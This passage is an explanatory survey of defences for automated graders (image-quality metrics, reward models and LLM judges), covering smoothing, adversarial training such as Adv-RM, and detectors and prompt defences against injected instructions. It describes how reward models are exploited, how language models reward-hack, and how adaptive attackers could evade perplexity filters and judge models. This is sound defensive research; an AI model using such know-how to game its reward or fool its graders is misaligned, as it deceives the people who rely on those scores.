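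On the benchmark's test images, with their 589,824 colour values, an attack that changes every value by 2/255 has a Euclidean size of

√589,824 × 2/255 = 768 × 0.00784 ≈ 6.0

This is about 32 times the certified radius. If the radius were on the larger scale, the ratio would be about 8,000. Within a radius of 0.19, an attacker could change 2,347 of the colour values (0.4% of the total) by one step each. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the whole image, each value would move by a sixteenth of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

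More computing power would not close the gap. With σ = 0.12 and 2,000 copies, the median theorem can cover changes of up to about 0.4. A million copies would extend this only to about 0.57, because the normal distribution has little probability in its tails. Adding more noise could cover a change of 6.0, but with 2,000 copies σ would have to be at least 1.8, nearly twice the distance from no brightness to full brightness, and nothing of the picture would remain visible. Shumitskaya and colleagues found that correlations were already poor with σ above 0.18, even with a denoiser.

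The attacks that smoothing rules out also do fairly little damage. In *Stochastic BIQA*, attacks of size 0.36 on 100 photographs raised the undefended metrics' scores by an average of 5.0% of their range. DMS-IQA guaranteed a rise of no more than 2.1%, and the measured rise was 0.14%. The researchers built these attacks against the undefended metric, but the guarantee would also hold against adaptive attacks of the same size. The attacks in the 2024 benchmark caused an average score error of 60.25%, so most of the damage that concerns defenders comes from changes well outside the certified region. *Position* argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

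Euclidean size is also a poor measure of attacks that recolour a photograph or shift parts of it, since these can change most pixel values by large amounts. The sharpening that video encoders use to raise VMAF is likewise much larger than a sixteenth of a step. Smoothing may still reduce the effect of such changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Each guarantee applies to one image, so a defender has to repeat the whole calculation to get bounds for a new one. Gushchin and colleagues list this and the computing time among the drawbacks of certified defences.

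### Noise on the features

The method in *FS-IQA* adds the noise later to try to avoid both the grain and the slow repeated grading. A neural quality metric first converts the image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe what it detected, and then computes the score from them. The conversion takes most of the time. The method performs it once on the clean image, reduces the result to 512 features between 0 and 1, makes 2,000 noisy copies of those features, and takes the median of the resulting scores. Only the layers after the main network need training.

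| Method | Rank correlation, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time without bounds | Time with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 3.8 s | 4.2 s |
| With ordinary denoiser | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.4 s | 7.9 s |
| DMS-IQA | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.4 s | 7.9 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.033 s | 6.9 s |

These are averages for three no-reference metrics on KonIQ-10k. The correlations in each column are hard to compare because σ is the strength of noise on pixels for the first three methods and on features for FS-IQA, so equal values don't imply equal protection. A fair comparison would match the methods on the size of image change they cover and the width of their bounds, then measure how well each one ranks images. Most of the time saving disappears if the defender wants bounds as well as a smoothed score.

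The bounds are also weaker in kind. The median theorem limits the effect of a change in the features, but an attacker changes pixels. To connect the two, Shumitskaya and colleagues compute how strongly a tiny change to the image can alter the features. They use the Jacobian, a table of how much each feature responds to each colour value, and take its largest singular value, ‖*J*‖, which is the greatest factor by which the conversion can magnify a tiny change. The image change they consider covered is then

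ε = σ*f* / ‖*J*‖

where σ*f* is the strength of the feature noise. This would be exact if the network responded in a straight line, but its response curves, and the magnification a short distance away may be greater than at the image itself. The image bound is therefore an estimate, whereas the bound from ordinary median smoothing is a proof. The estimate visibly breaks down when ‖*J*‖ is close to zero, because the formula then gives an enormous ε. The method abstains in those cases, which made up 1.5% of the total.

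Shumitskaya and colleagues also tested changes far larger than their bounds cover. They attacked 100 photographs with ten gradient steps at several strengths. The undefended metric's scores rose by up to 60%, while the defended scores fell, as they should for visibly damaged pictures. Their description suggests they built the attacks against the undefended metric, so an attacker who targeted the defended version might do considerably better, as adaptive attackers did against purification.

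### Metrics with a built-in limit

A designer can also limit a metric's sensitivity directly, without any noise. A function is Lipschitz with constant *L* if

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

for every pair of inputs, so that its output never changes more than *L* times as much as its input. If every layer of a network has a constant of 1, the whole network does too. Ghazanfari and colleagues used such a network in 2023 for LipSim, a full-reference metric that measures how similar two images look. The limit holds with certainty and for changes of any size, and the metric grades each image once instead of thousands of times.

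Shumitskaya and colleagues argue that LipSim doesn't replace smoothing because the restriction on its layers lowers accuracy and because it is a single metric, not a method that can protect other metrics. They expect the loss of accuracy to be harder to avoid in no-reference metrics, which usually have more complicated networks. A defender who already relies on another metric would have to replace it with LipSim, but could add smoothing to it without changing it.

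The two approaches are closely related. As Shumitskaya and colleagues note, averaging a bounded function over Gaussian noise also makes it Lipschitz. Both approaches therefore face the same conflict, because a metric has to respond to small faults but not to small attacks. A metric that ignored every change of size 6.0 would ignore an invisible attack spread over the whole image, but it would also miss a visible blotch of about 130 pixels, each altered by 30% of full brightness.

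### Why words are harder to smooth

The voting version of smoothing seems well suited to text graders, since pairwise judges and safety classifiers give verdicts instead of scores. Reward models also fit this scheme. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward modelling as binary classification of the reward margin and introduces the certified radius in that setting. The margin is the difference between two answers' rewards, and the first answer wins if it is positive. The radius measures how large a change can be without altering the verdict.

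Adding noise to text is difficult because a token, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a defender could add Gaussian noise to those numbers. The theorem would then protect the verdict against small shifts in the embeddings. But an attacker replaces one token with another, which may move the embedding much farther than the radius. Inserting a word is worse, since it adds a new embedding and shifts the positions of all the later ones. Most points inside the radius also correspond to no text, so much of the guarantee would cover attacks that nobody can submit.

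Random deletion is a more natural kind of noise for text. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses this approach and adapts the deletion rate. In the simplest form of random deletion, the defender deletes each token with probability *p*, runs the grader on what remains, and repeats this many times. Suppose an attacker has inserted *k* tokens. With probability *p*ᵏ, the deletion removes all of them, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as it would without the attack. If a verdict had a share *P* of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least *p*ᵏ × *P* afterward. With two possible verdicts, the winner cannot change as long as this product is above one half.

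The guarantee is weak for long answers. If the correct verdict gets 95% of the votes and the defender deletes half of the tokens, the guarantee doesn't cover even one inserted token, because 0.5 × 0.95 is below one half. With 90% deletion, it covers six. But the grader then sees only about a tenth of the answer each time, which is too little to check a proof, and the correct verdict would probably not get 95% of the votes. A safety classifier is more likely to reach that share, since a few remaining words may reveal that a text is about making a weapon. Attack phrases of a few words might fall within such a bound, but an injected instruction followed by a fake evaluation would usually be far too long.

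Repetition is also a bigger problem for language models than for image metrics. A judge that takes one second per answer would need over half an hour for 2,000 noisy copies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem for models that take both pictures and text, by working out how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples. Because these models write free text, the method also adds a classifier that sorts their outputs into classes before the vote. The guarantee covers only changes to the picture. It could be useful for a judge that examines screenshots, but it would not cover attacks through text that the judge reads.

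## Adversarial training of image metrics and reward models

Adversarial training changes the grader itself, unlike purification and smoothing, which change its input. The developer attacks the grader during training and corrects its scores for the attacked items, so that it learns not to reward them. Training takes longer, but grading is as fast as before, a large advantage over smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies. However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, and it may not work against attacks that differ from those used in training.

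### Attacking the grader during training

Ordinary training adjusts a metric's weights, *ω*, until its scores are close to human ratings. In adversarial training, the scores must stay close even after the most damaging change allowed. Gushchin and colleagues give the standard objective:

min over *ω* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* its human rating, *δ* the change to the image, and *L* the loss, which grows as the score moves away from the rating. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker chooses *δ* to maximize the loss, and in the outer part, the developer trains the model to minimize that maximum.

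Finding the most damaging change exactly is impractical for a neural network, so developers approximate it with a short attack. For each batch of images, the training program uses the gradient of the current metric to alter the images within the limit ε, scores the altered images, and adjusts the metric's weights to bring those scores closer to their targets. It then uses the adjusted metric to attack the next batch. Gushchin and colleagues run two steps per batch of APGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size. Each attack step requires a gradient, as does the weight update, so training takes roughly three times as much computation as usual.

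Adversarial training changes the metric's weights and adds no separate defence that an attacker could overlook, so an attack that uses gradients from the new weights is already adaptive. A fair evaluation has to attack the retrained metric, because images prepared against the old weights would be a much easier test.

### Choosing a target for an attacked image

The rating *y* in the objective was given to the original image, but the metric is scoring the attacked one, which may look worse. Suppose people rated a photograph 70 out of 100 and would give the attacked version 62. If the developer keeps 70 as the target, the metric learns that this kind of noise doesn't lower quality. It may then overrate photographs that are noisy for ordinary reasons, such as poor light.

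Collecting new ratings would solve the problem, but far too many would be needed. The attacks change with the model's weights, so every pass through the training data produces new images. Ten passes through KonIQ-10k, at about 120 ratings per photograph, would require about 12 million ratings, and people would have to supply them during training.

Gushchin and colleagues instead lower the old rating according to how much the attack changed the picture. They measure the change with either SSIM or LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. A simple version would multiply the rating by SSIM, so if the photograph rated 70 had an SSIM of 0.95 after the attack, its new target would be 66.5.

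The adjusted target is only an estimate, because both measures reflect how close an image is to the original, not how good it is. A change that improved a dull photograph would still lower its target. This matters little for gradient noise, which rarely improves a picture, but it could matter for attacks that sharpen or recolour.

In the 2024 version of their benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues tried SSIM and LPIPS with limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. SSIM with a limit of 2/255 worked best, and SSIM ranked attacked images better than LPIPS did. One possible reason is that LPIPS is itself a neural network, so adversarial noise may distort its estimate of the damage.

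Training with larger limits made the metrics less robust overall but improved their rankings of clean images. This is surprising, because training against stronger attacks should make metrics more robust and less accurate. The short training attack may explain the result, since it has only two steps to cover a larger distance and so probably produces coarse noise that the metric can easily recognise. The metric could then learn to give images with that noise lower scores and otherwise score much as before, which would preserve its accuracy on clean images but leave it vulnerable to finer attacks.

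Adversarial training takes so much computation that Gushchin and colleagues tested it on only two of their seven metrics, Linearity and KonCept. They chose these two, which both use convolutional networks, because the metrics agree well with human ratings and are easy to attack. The best settings could differ for other architectures. The 2025 version of their work compares 30 defences, including training-based ones, on nine metrics.

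In the *BiRQA* experiment, adversarial training protected the metric against AutoAttack better than DiffPure did, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Making the metric less sensitive

A related method trains the metric to respond less to small changes of any kind. Because the effect of a small pixel attack grows with the sum of the gradient's absolute values, a metric with a smaller sum should be harder to attack. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, add a penalty on this sum to the training loss. Penalising it directly would require the gradient of a gradient, which is slow to compute for large networks, so they estimate it with one small step:

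loss = rating loss + λ × [(*f*(*x* + *hd*) − *f*(*x*)) / *h*]²

For each colour value, *d* is +1 or −1, whichever raises the score. The step size *h* is 0.01, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction measures how fast the score rises when an attacker moves every colour value in the direction *d*.

A one-step gradient attack would produce the image *x* + *hd*, so this method is closely related to adversarial training, but it uses the metric's own score for the original image as the target instead of the human rating. The developer doesn't need to rate the attacked image but has to assume that its quality has not changed. Liu and colleagues state this assumption, and in their tests they keep the SSIM of most attacked images above 0.9. The penalty still applies to small changes that people would notice and dislike, such as fine grain.

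The researchers trained four metrics on 80% of the photographs in CLIVE and tested them on the rest. They report that the penalty reduced score changes under attack. The table shows how much the penalty reduced accuracy on unattacked images. The error is the root-mean-square distance from human ratings on a 100-point scale.

| Metric | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, with penalty | Error, ordinary | Error, with penalty |
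|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 | 0.859 | 9.91 | 12.58 |
| DBCNN | 0.866 | 0.856 | 10.90 | 13.14 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 | 0.820 | 12.73 | 13.17 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 | 0.871 | 26.08 | 23.83 |

All four metrics rank clean images slightly less accurately with the penalty, and HyperIQA loses the most accuracy. DBCNN's error rises by a fifth, although its ranking hardly changes. This may be partly because a metric can reduce its gradient by squeezing its scores together. If every score moved halfway towards the middle of the scale, the gradient would halve and the ranking would stay the same. An attack would move a score only half as far, but the gaps between unattacked images would also be half as wide, so the attacked image would overtake just as many other images. The rating loss discourages this but does not prevent it. A smaller score change is therefore weak evidence of robustness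 unless the ranking of attacked images also improves.

The formula also gives the gradient only at the original image. A metric's gradient may be small there but large a short distance away, where a multi-step attack could find it. Adversarial training with a multi-step attack covers more of the area around the image but takes more compute.

### Adv-RM and its learned attacker

The rating problem is easier for developers of reward models, because a reward model learns from pairs of answers and the developer only needs to know which answer in each pair is worse. Finding bad answers that the reward model scores highly is harder. Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea of searching for such answers to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed looking for answers on which reward models and human annotators disagree, but did not build a system to do it. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained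 a grader against an adversary on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, but most of what a reward model has to judge cannot be checked this way.

Adv-RM uses a second reward model in place of the annotators. The attacker is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several answers to each prompt, and the training makes answers with higher rewards more likely in future. If *R*₁ is the reward model under attack and *R*₂ is the second one, the attacker's reward is

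*R*₁(answer) − λ*R*₂(answer)

provided that *R*₁ scores the answer above the average for an ordinary language model's answers to the same prompt. Below that threshold, the attacker receives a much lower reward that depends only on *R*₁. This pushes it to satisfy *R*₁ first and then to make *R*₂ dislike the answer.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker's reward depends far more on a low score from the second reward model than on a high score from the first. For example, suppose both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer scores 4 with *R*₁ and 1 with *R*₂, both above average. Another scores 1 with *R*₁ but −2 with *R*₂, which is well below average. With λ = 1, the attacker's reward is 3 for both answers. With λ = 10, it is −6 for the first and 21 for the second, which directs the search towards answers that are probably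 bad.

The researchers then keep an answer from the attacker only if *R*₁ scores it above the average for ordinary answers and the weighted difference between the two models' scores is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its usual value. The next section discusses how well such disagreement works as a warning sign.

They tested each part of the method by removing it. An answer counted as a success if *R*₁ rated it above average but the gold-standard reward model rated it far below average.

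| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.9% |
| Without filtering | 73.3% |
| With equal weights for the two reward models | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold for *R*₁ | 0.0% |

Without the threshold, the attacker can probably get the highest reward by writing answers that every reward model scores low, and those answers fool none of the models. Ordinary training against a reward model is also an inefficient way to find its weaknesses. When Bukharin and colleagues ran it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, the answers met the same strict standard on only 1.3% of test prompts. Many were still good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

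Adv-RM found different weaknesses in different reward models. Skywork 27B gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B accepted nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on Skywork worked weakly on other models, and those on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. A developer therefore can't count on reusing attacks made for someone else's reward model.

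### What Adv-RM's training achieved

To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt. They mark the ordinary answer as preferred and the attack as rejected, without asking annotators. The ordinary answer must score above average on *R*₁, so that a poor answer is not marked as preferred. Some labels are probably still wrong, since human annotators did not confirm every attack.

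They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they train a new attacker against it, add the new attacks to the data, and train again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds. This result applies only to the same kind of attacker, which depends on a second reward model to recognise bad answers. If both reward models overrate the same bad answers, the attacker is not rewarded for finding them, and the training data will contain no examples of them.

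In the synthetic experiment, language models did best when the reward model used to train them had been hardened with about 1,000 adversarial pairs. Adding more pairs made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them.

With two rounds of Adv-RM, the whole process takes 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the ordinary process. Training an eight-billion-parameter reward model takes 32 GPU-hours, and training a language model against it takes 192. The developer trains three reward models, two attackers and the final language model, which comes to 3 × 32 + 3 × 192 = 672. This sum doesn't seem to include the second reward model that each attacker needs, so the total would be somewhat higher for a developer who doesn't already have one. The computation required also explains why Adv-RM updates its attacks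 only twice, whereas training for an image metric can update them with every batch.

Adv-RM mainly made training more stable. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model improved for a while, then got worse as it began to exploit the reward model's errors. One trained with the Adv-RM reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps, though its best result was only slightly higher. A developer who stopped ordinary training when the model was at its best would therefore gain little from Adv-RM, but finding that point requires an independent measure of quality, and small declines are easy to miss.

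Bukharin and colleagues measured these improvements on 128 prompts, using Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama-Nemotron reward model as judges. No people rated the trained language models. Llama 405B had missed most of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron that human annotators confirmed, so the trained models could in principle have learned faults that these judges also overlook.

On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, the hardened model scored 83.99 and the ordinary one 83.29. The gain came from difficult conversations (61.18 to 64.04) and reasoning (89.38 to 90.70), while the score on easier conversations fell from 97.21 to 96.09. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to decide which version of each model to keep during training, so it isn't an independent test. The result suggests that the extra robustness did not reduce accuracy much, but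 a difference of 0.7 points is too small to establish an improvement.

Two simpler methods change the training data without using an attacker. RRM, which Bukharin and colleagues use for comparison, adds answers written for other prompts as rejected examples, so that the reward model learns to check whether an answer addresses the question. RRM performed well, though training with Adv-RM remained stable for longer. A developer could use both. The other method, from reWordBench, trains a reward model to give paraphrases of an answer similar scores. Tamber and colleagues point out that the reWordBench work did not examine whether this protects against adversarial attacks.

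### Five training methods and their combination

Tamber and colleagues have the same criticism of Adv-RM, whose hardened models Bukharin and colleagues did not test against standard word-editing attacks. Their own study trains text graders in five ways and tests each version against several kinds of attack:

- Training on simple edits uses text with inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words.
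- HotFlip training uses the gradient to choose replacement tokens that should raise the score.
- PGD training shifts the numerical embeddings of the tokens slightly, in the direction that increases the loss.
- Injection training inserts unrelated sentences into the text.
- Paraphrase training pulls the scores of an answer and its paraphrase together.

The combined version uses the first four. The researchers left out paraphrasing because it gave little protection.

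For simple edits, HotFlip and inserted sentences, they avoid having to give the altered text a label. They add a penalty to the training loss,

*w* × max(0, *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*))²

where *f*(*x*) is the score of the original text, *f*(*x*′) is the score of the altered copy, and *w* sets the strength. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is 0.09*w*. If the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty. The reward model can therefore mark an answer down as far as it likes for the damage, and the developer never has to say how much worse the answer has become. The rule is wrong only when an edit happens to improve the text.

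The reward model in these tests was a three-billion-parameter version of Llama. Tamber and colleagues attacked three rejected answers to each of 100 prompts. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with the average number of edits in brackets. For inserted sentences, success means any rise in the preferred answer's score. Accuracy is the average share of human preferences that a model predicted correctly on two benchmarks.

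| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Natural-looking swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
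| Injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrase | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

The combined training reduced the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, but it barely affected natural-looking word swaps proposed by a language model. Of 300 such attacks, 298 succeeded against the ordinary reward model and 291 against the one given the combined training.

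The number of edits rose for every attack, although failed attacks exaggerate the increase because each counts as 512 edits. Without the failures, the average rose from about 68 to 135 for simple edits and from about 45 to 70 for natural-looking swaps. The attacker has to change much more of the answer but usually still succeeds. Some of those successes may be deserved, since 70 sensible word changes can improve a rejected answer.

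Tamber and colleagues also question earlier research's emphasis on gradient-based attacks such as HotFlip. Natural-looking swaps needed about half as many edits against the ordinary reward model, and an attacker can make them without access to the model's weights.

### Why protection against one attack may not cover another

HotFlip training cut the success rate of HotFlip swaps by 27 percentage points but reduced that of inserted sentences only from 2.33% to 2.04%. The gap was clearer for rerankers, models that reorder the passages found by a search engine. Inserted sentences raised the ordinary reranker's score in 21.1% of cases. Training on simple edits increased this rate slightly, to 23.0%, while injection training reduced it to 0.2%. But injection training did not help the reranker with word edits, and the success rate of HotFlip swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%.

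A likely reason is that each kind of training teaches the grader to use a different clue. Simple edits leave misspelled and duplicated words, which a grader can learn to penalize without getting better at judging the answer. Natural-looking word swaps produce fluent text without those signs. An inserted sentence may also be fluent, so the grader has to detect that it is irrelevant to the prompt. PGD training protects against small shifts in the embeddings, but replacing a whole word can cause a much larger shift.

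The training examples are also much simpler than the attacks. Tamber and colleagues make each altered copy in a single step, whereas the attacks search for up to 512 steps and keep the most effective edits. A reward model may learn not to reward any single edit used in training, yet still raise its score for an unusual combination of a hundred edits. Training on longer attacks might help but would take far more computation.

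Training against one type of attack gave more protection against others in reward models than in rerankers. Injection training lowered the success rate of simple edits against the reward model from 93.3% to 85.0%, a larger effect than PGD training had. Perhaps learning to discount irrelevant material also makes a reward model less responsive to odd words. Because the result differed for rerankers, a developer would have to check each type of grader for this broader protection.

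### Why accuracy need not fall

Making an image metric less sensitive usually makes it somewhat less accurate, because fine noise and slight blur are real faults that the metric should detect. The text penalties conflict less with accuracy. Neither a misspelling nor an irrelevant sentence should improve an answer's score, so a reward model that learns this also judges quality better. Training on altered copies may even improve its scoring of unmanipulated text by discouraging it from relying on accidental features of the original data.

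The results fit this explanation. On unaltered, held-out preference pairs, all five methods and their combination had a lower loss (0.171 to 0.177) than ordinary training (0.184). The combined method also raised average search quality from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers. Reward model accuracy on the public benchmarks ranged from 62.7% to 63.4%, too narrow a range to show which was best.

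This outcome is more likely because of how Tamber and colleagues chose the training strength. They tried several strengths for each method and aimed to use the one with the lowest loss on unaltered pairs as the medium setting, the one shown in the table. The result shows that a developer can find a strength that does no harm, but other strengths may still do harm. For a larger reward model with eight billion parameters, the high setting of the combined method had a higher loss than ordinary training.

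### Language models trained on the hardened reward model

Tamber and colleagues used the larger reward model to train a language model of the same size, and compared the results with those from an ordinary reward model. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers to 1,774 prompts from two public benchmarks, comparing each pair in both orders. The penalty β limits how far the language model can move from its starting point.

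| Strength of adversarial training | β | Hardened reward model wins | Ties | Ordinary reward model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. In the first row, the side using the hardened reward model wins about 52% of comparisons, excluding ties. Language models trained with hardened reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting point, which Tamber and colleagues interpret as a sign of less reward hacking.

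The effect of β makes that interpretation less certain. The hardened reward model had a larger advantage with the stronger penalty (β = 0.02) than with the weaker one (β = 0.01). If it helped mainly by preventing reward hacking, the opposite should be true, because a weaker penalty leaves more room for hacking. The language model trained with the ordinary reward model also beat the untrained one more often with the weaker penalty (55.5% wins) than with the stronger one (52.5%), so weakening the penalty had not yet done any harm that the judge could detect.

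Robustness probably contributed something to the advantage that accuracy tests do not measure. Tamber and colleagues argue from the high-strength results that ordinary accuracy does not explain the advantage. The reward model trained at high strength had a worse loss on honest pairs than the ordinary one, yet the language models trained with it did about as well as those from the medium setting.

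The comparison still depends on one judge model, Gemini 3 Flash. Of the 1,774 prompts, 1,024 come from WildBench v2 and 750 from Arena-Hard v2, the benchmark on which Liu, Yu and colleagues' Llama model had earned high scores by misleading GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Flash may be harder to mislead, but the preference gap is only four to seven points, so human ratings could change the result.

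## Detecting and filtering attacks, and combining several graders

Developers often can't retrain a grader, especially when it is a commercial model whose weights they can't access. They can still block suspicious submissions, change the prompt around them, or compare the scores of several graders.

### How a detector works

A detector computes a number from the submission, compares it with a threshold, and then either blocks the submission or passes it to the grader. Li and colleagues write this as

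*G*(*P*, *r*) = safe if *M* ≤ τ, unsafe if *M* > τ

where *P* is the prompt, *r* the answer, *M* the computed signal and τ the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest answers. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms at the same threshold.

A common signal for text is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text:

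perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Attacks that search for effective tokens often produce gibberish, which has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Measuring perplexity over a long answer can hide a short attack. Suppose an answer has 180 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each and 20 attack tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each. The attack alone has a perplexity of 5,000, but the whole answer has a perplexity of only about 35. Windowed perplexity avoids this problem by computing a value for each short stretch of text, so one strange passage is enough to flag the answer. However, long answers have more windows and are therefore more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each window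 of an honest answer had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, an answer with ten windows would have an 18% chance of being blocked.

Both versions detect unusual text, which is only loosely related to manipulation. An instruction to the judge in plain English is easy to predict, so it may have low perplexity. An honest answer may have high perplexity because it contains rare names or code, or is in a language the model predicts poorly.

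A third kind of detector uses a second language model to check whether the answer looks like an attempt at manipulation. This model can recognise a fluent instruction that a perplexity filter would miss. It requires one extra model call per answer, and because it reads the attacker's text, an attacker may be able to mislead it in the same way as the judge.

For image-quality metrics, the benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues concentrates on purification, smoothing and adversarial training. But purification could also help detect attacks. For example, mirroring an ordinary photograph hardly changes its score, so a large gap between the scores of an image and its mirrored copy would suggest an attack. An attacker who expected this check would need to raise both scores, which is harder than raising one but may well be possible.

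### Changing the text or the prompt

Preventive measures let every submission through but are meant to make attacks harmless. Re-tokenisation, for example, breaks words into smaller tokens than usual, so the judge might receive a word as four tokens instead of one. This disrupts attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens, but it also presents honest answers to the judge in an unfamiliar form.

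The other measures change the prompt. Delimiters mark where the submitted answer begins and ends. Sandwich prevention repeats the judging instructions after the answer, so the attacker's text does not come last. Instructional prevention adds a warning that the answer may contain attempts to influence the judge.

Chen and colleagues' StruQ separates instructions and data more strictly by putting them in different parts of a structured prompt and training the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part. Li and colleagues wanted defences that work without changing the judge, so they tested an adaptation that omits the training but keeps the structured format and removes reserved markers from the submitted answer. Without the training, the judge may be less likely to treat the two parts differently.

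### Results on translation

Li and colleagues tested three detectors and five preventive measures on translations in six directions, between English and each of Chinese, German and Yoruba. The table shows each defence's average remaining attack success and the share of benign utility it kept. The combined risk is the average of the remaining attack success and the lost utility.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Combined risk |
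|---|---|---|---|
| None (calculated) | 59.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Perplexity | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Second language model | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9% |
| Sandwich prevention | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8% |
| Instructional prevention | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| Adapted StruQ | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9% |

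Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks but kept less than a third of the benign utility. Delimiters, sandwich prevention and instructional prevention kept over 92% of it, but attacks succeeded slightly more often with them than without. The second language model was the only defence that more than halved attack success and kept most of the benign utility.

For a detector, benign utility is the share of honest answers it accepts. For a preventive measure such as re-tokenisation, it is how well the judge's scores for honest answers match the scores it gave without the defence. The developer knows which answers a detector has blocked and can send them to a person, but can't tell from a score whether re-tokenisation has distorted it.

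The perplexity filter did no better than blocking answers at random. It rejected 56.7% of honest answers and cut the attack success rate from 59.7% to 27.7%. Rejecting 56.7% of all answers at random would have cut it to about 26%. Windowed perplexity left an attack success rate of 21.7%, only a little better than the 24% expected from rejecting the same share of answers at random. The second language model did detect some attacks, because it left a rate of 27.3%, while rejecting a third of all answers at random would have left 40%.

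The poor results may be partly due to the choice of languages, since a model that has seen little Yoruba will assign a high perplexity to good Yoruba translations. The share of honest answers that the perplexity filters accepted varied greatly between translation directions, with standard deviations of 23 to 25 percentage points. The samples may also have been very small. The three detectors' acceptance rates correspond exactly to 13, 12 and 20 out of 30 answers, and their spreads are consistent with five honest answers per direction. If the samples were that small, the second language model's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about one half to over four fifths.

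### What the combined risk assumes

Li and colleagues conclude that the second language model offers the best overall balance because its combined risk, 30.3%, is the lowest of the eight defences. They do not compare it with having no defence, but their figures make this easy to calculate. For seven of the eight defences, the remaining attack success and the reported reduction add up to 59.7%, which must be the success rate without a defence. An undefended judge keeps all its benign utility, so its combined risk is

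(59.7% + 0%) / 2 = 29.9%

By this measure, none of the eight defences was better than doing nothing. The figures for the adapted StruQ defence imply a different baseline of 66.3%, which would give an undefended judge a combined risk of 33.2%, still below StruQ's 37.9%. The gap between 29.9% and 30.3% is far too small to show that the second language model does harm, since its combined risk had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across the translation directions. But if attack success and lost utility matter equally, the test gives no evidence of a net benefit either.

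The equal weighting is hard to justify in general. If a successful attack does as much harm as a wrongly blocked honest answer, equal weighting is right only when half of all submissions are attacks, and in that case the second language model performs almost the same as no defence. If only 1% of submissions are attacks, the detector prevents about three successful attacks per 1,000 submissions and blocks 330 honest ones. It is then worth using only if a successful attack does more than about 100 times as much harm as a blocked honest answer.

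A detector that wrongly flags a third of honest entries might still be worth using in some settings. In a public benchmark, a fraudulent first place could mislead thousands of people, while an honest entrant who was blocked could appeal. But a university that used the same detector on exam answers would wrongly accuse a third of its honest students. The three prompt measures that attacks got past slightly more often would not look useful in this test, however missed attacks were weighted against false accusations.

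None of these attacks was adaptive. An attacker who expected a perplexity filter would avoid strange-looking text, and one who expected a second language model would try to mislead both models at once. More attacks would then probably succeed, while the loss of benign utility would stay the same.

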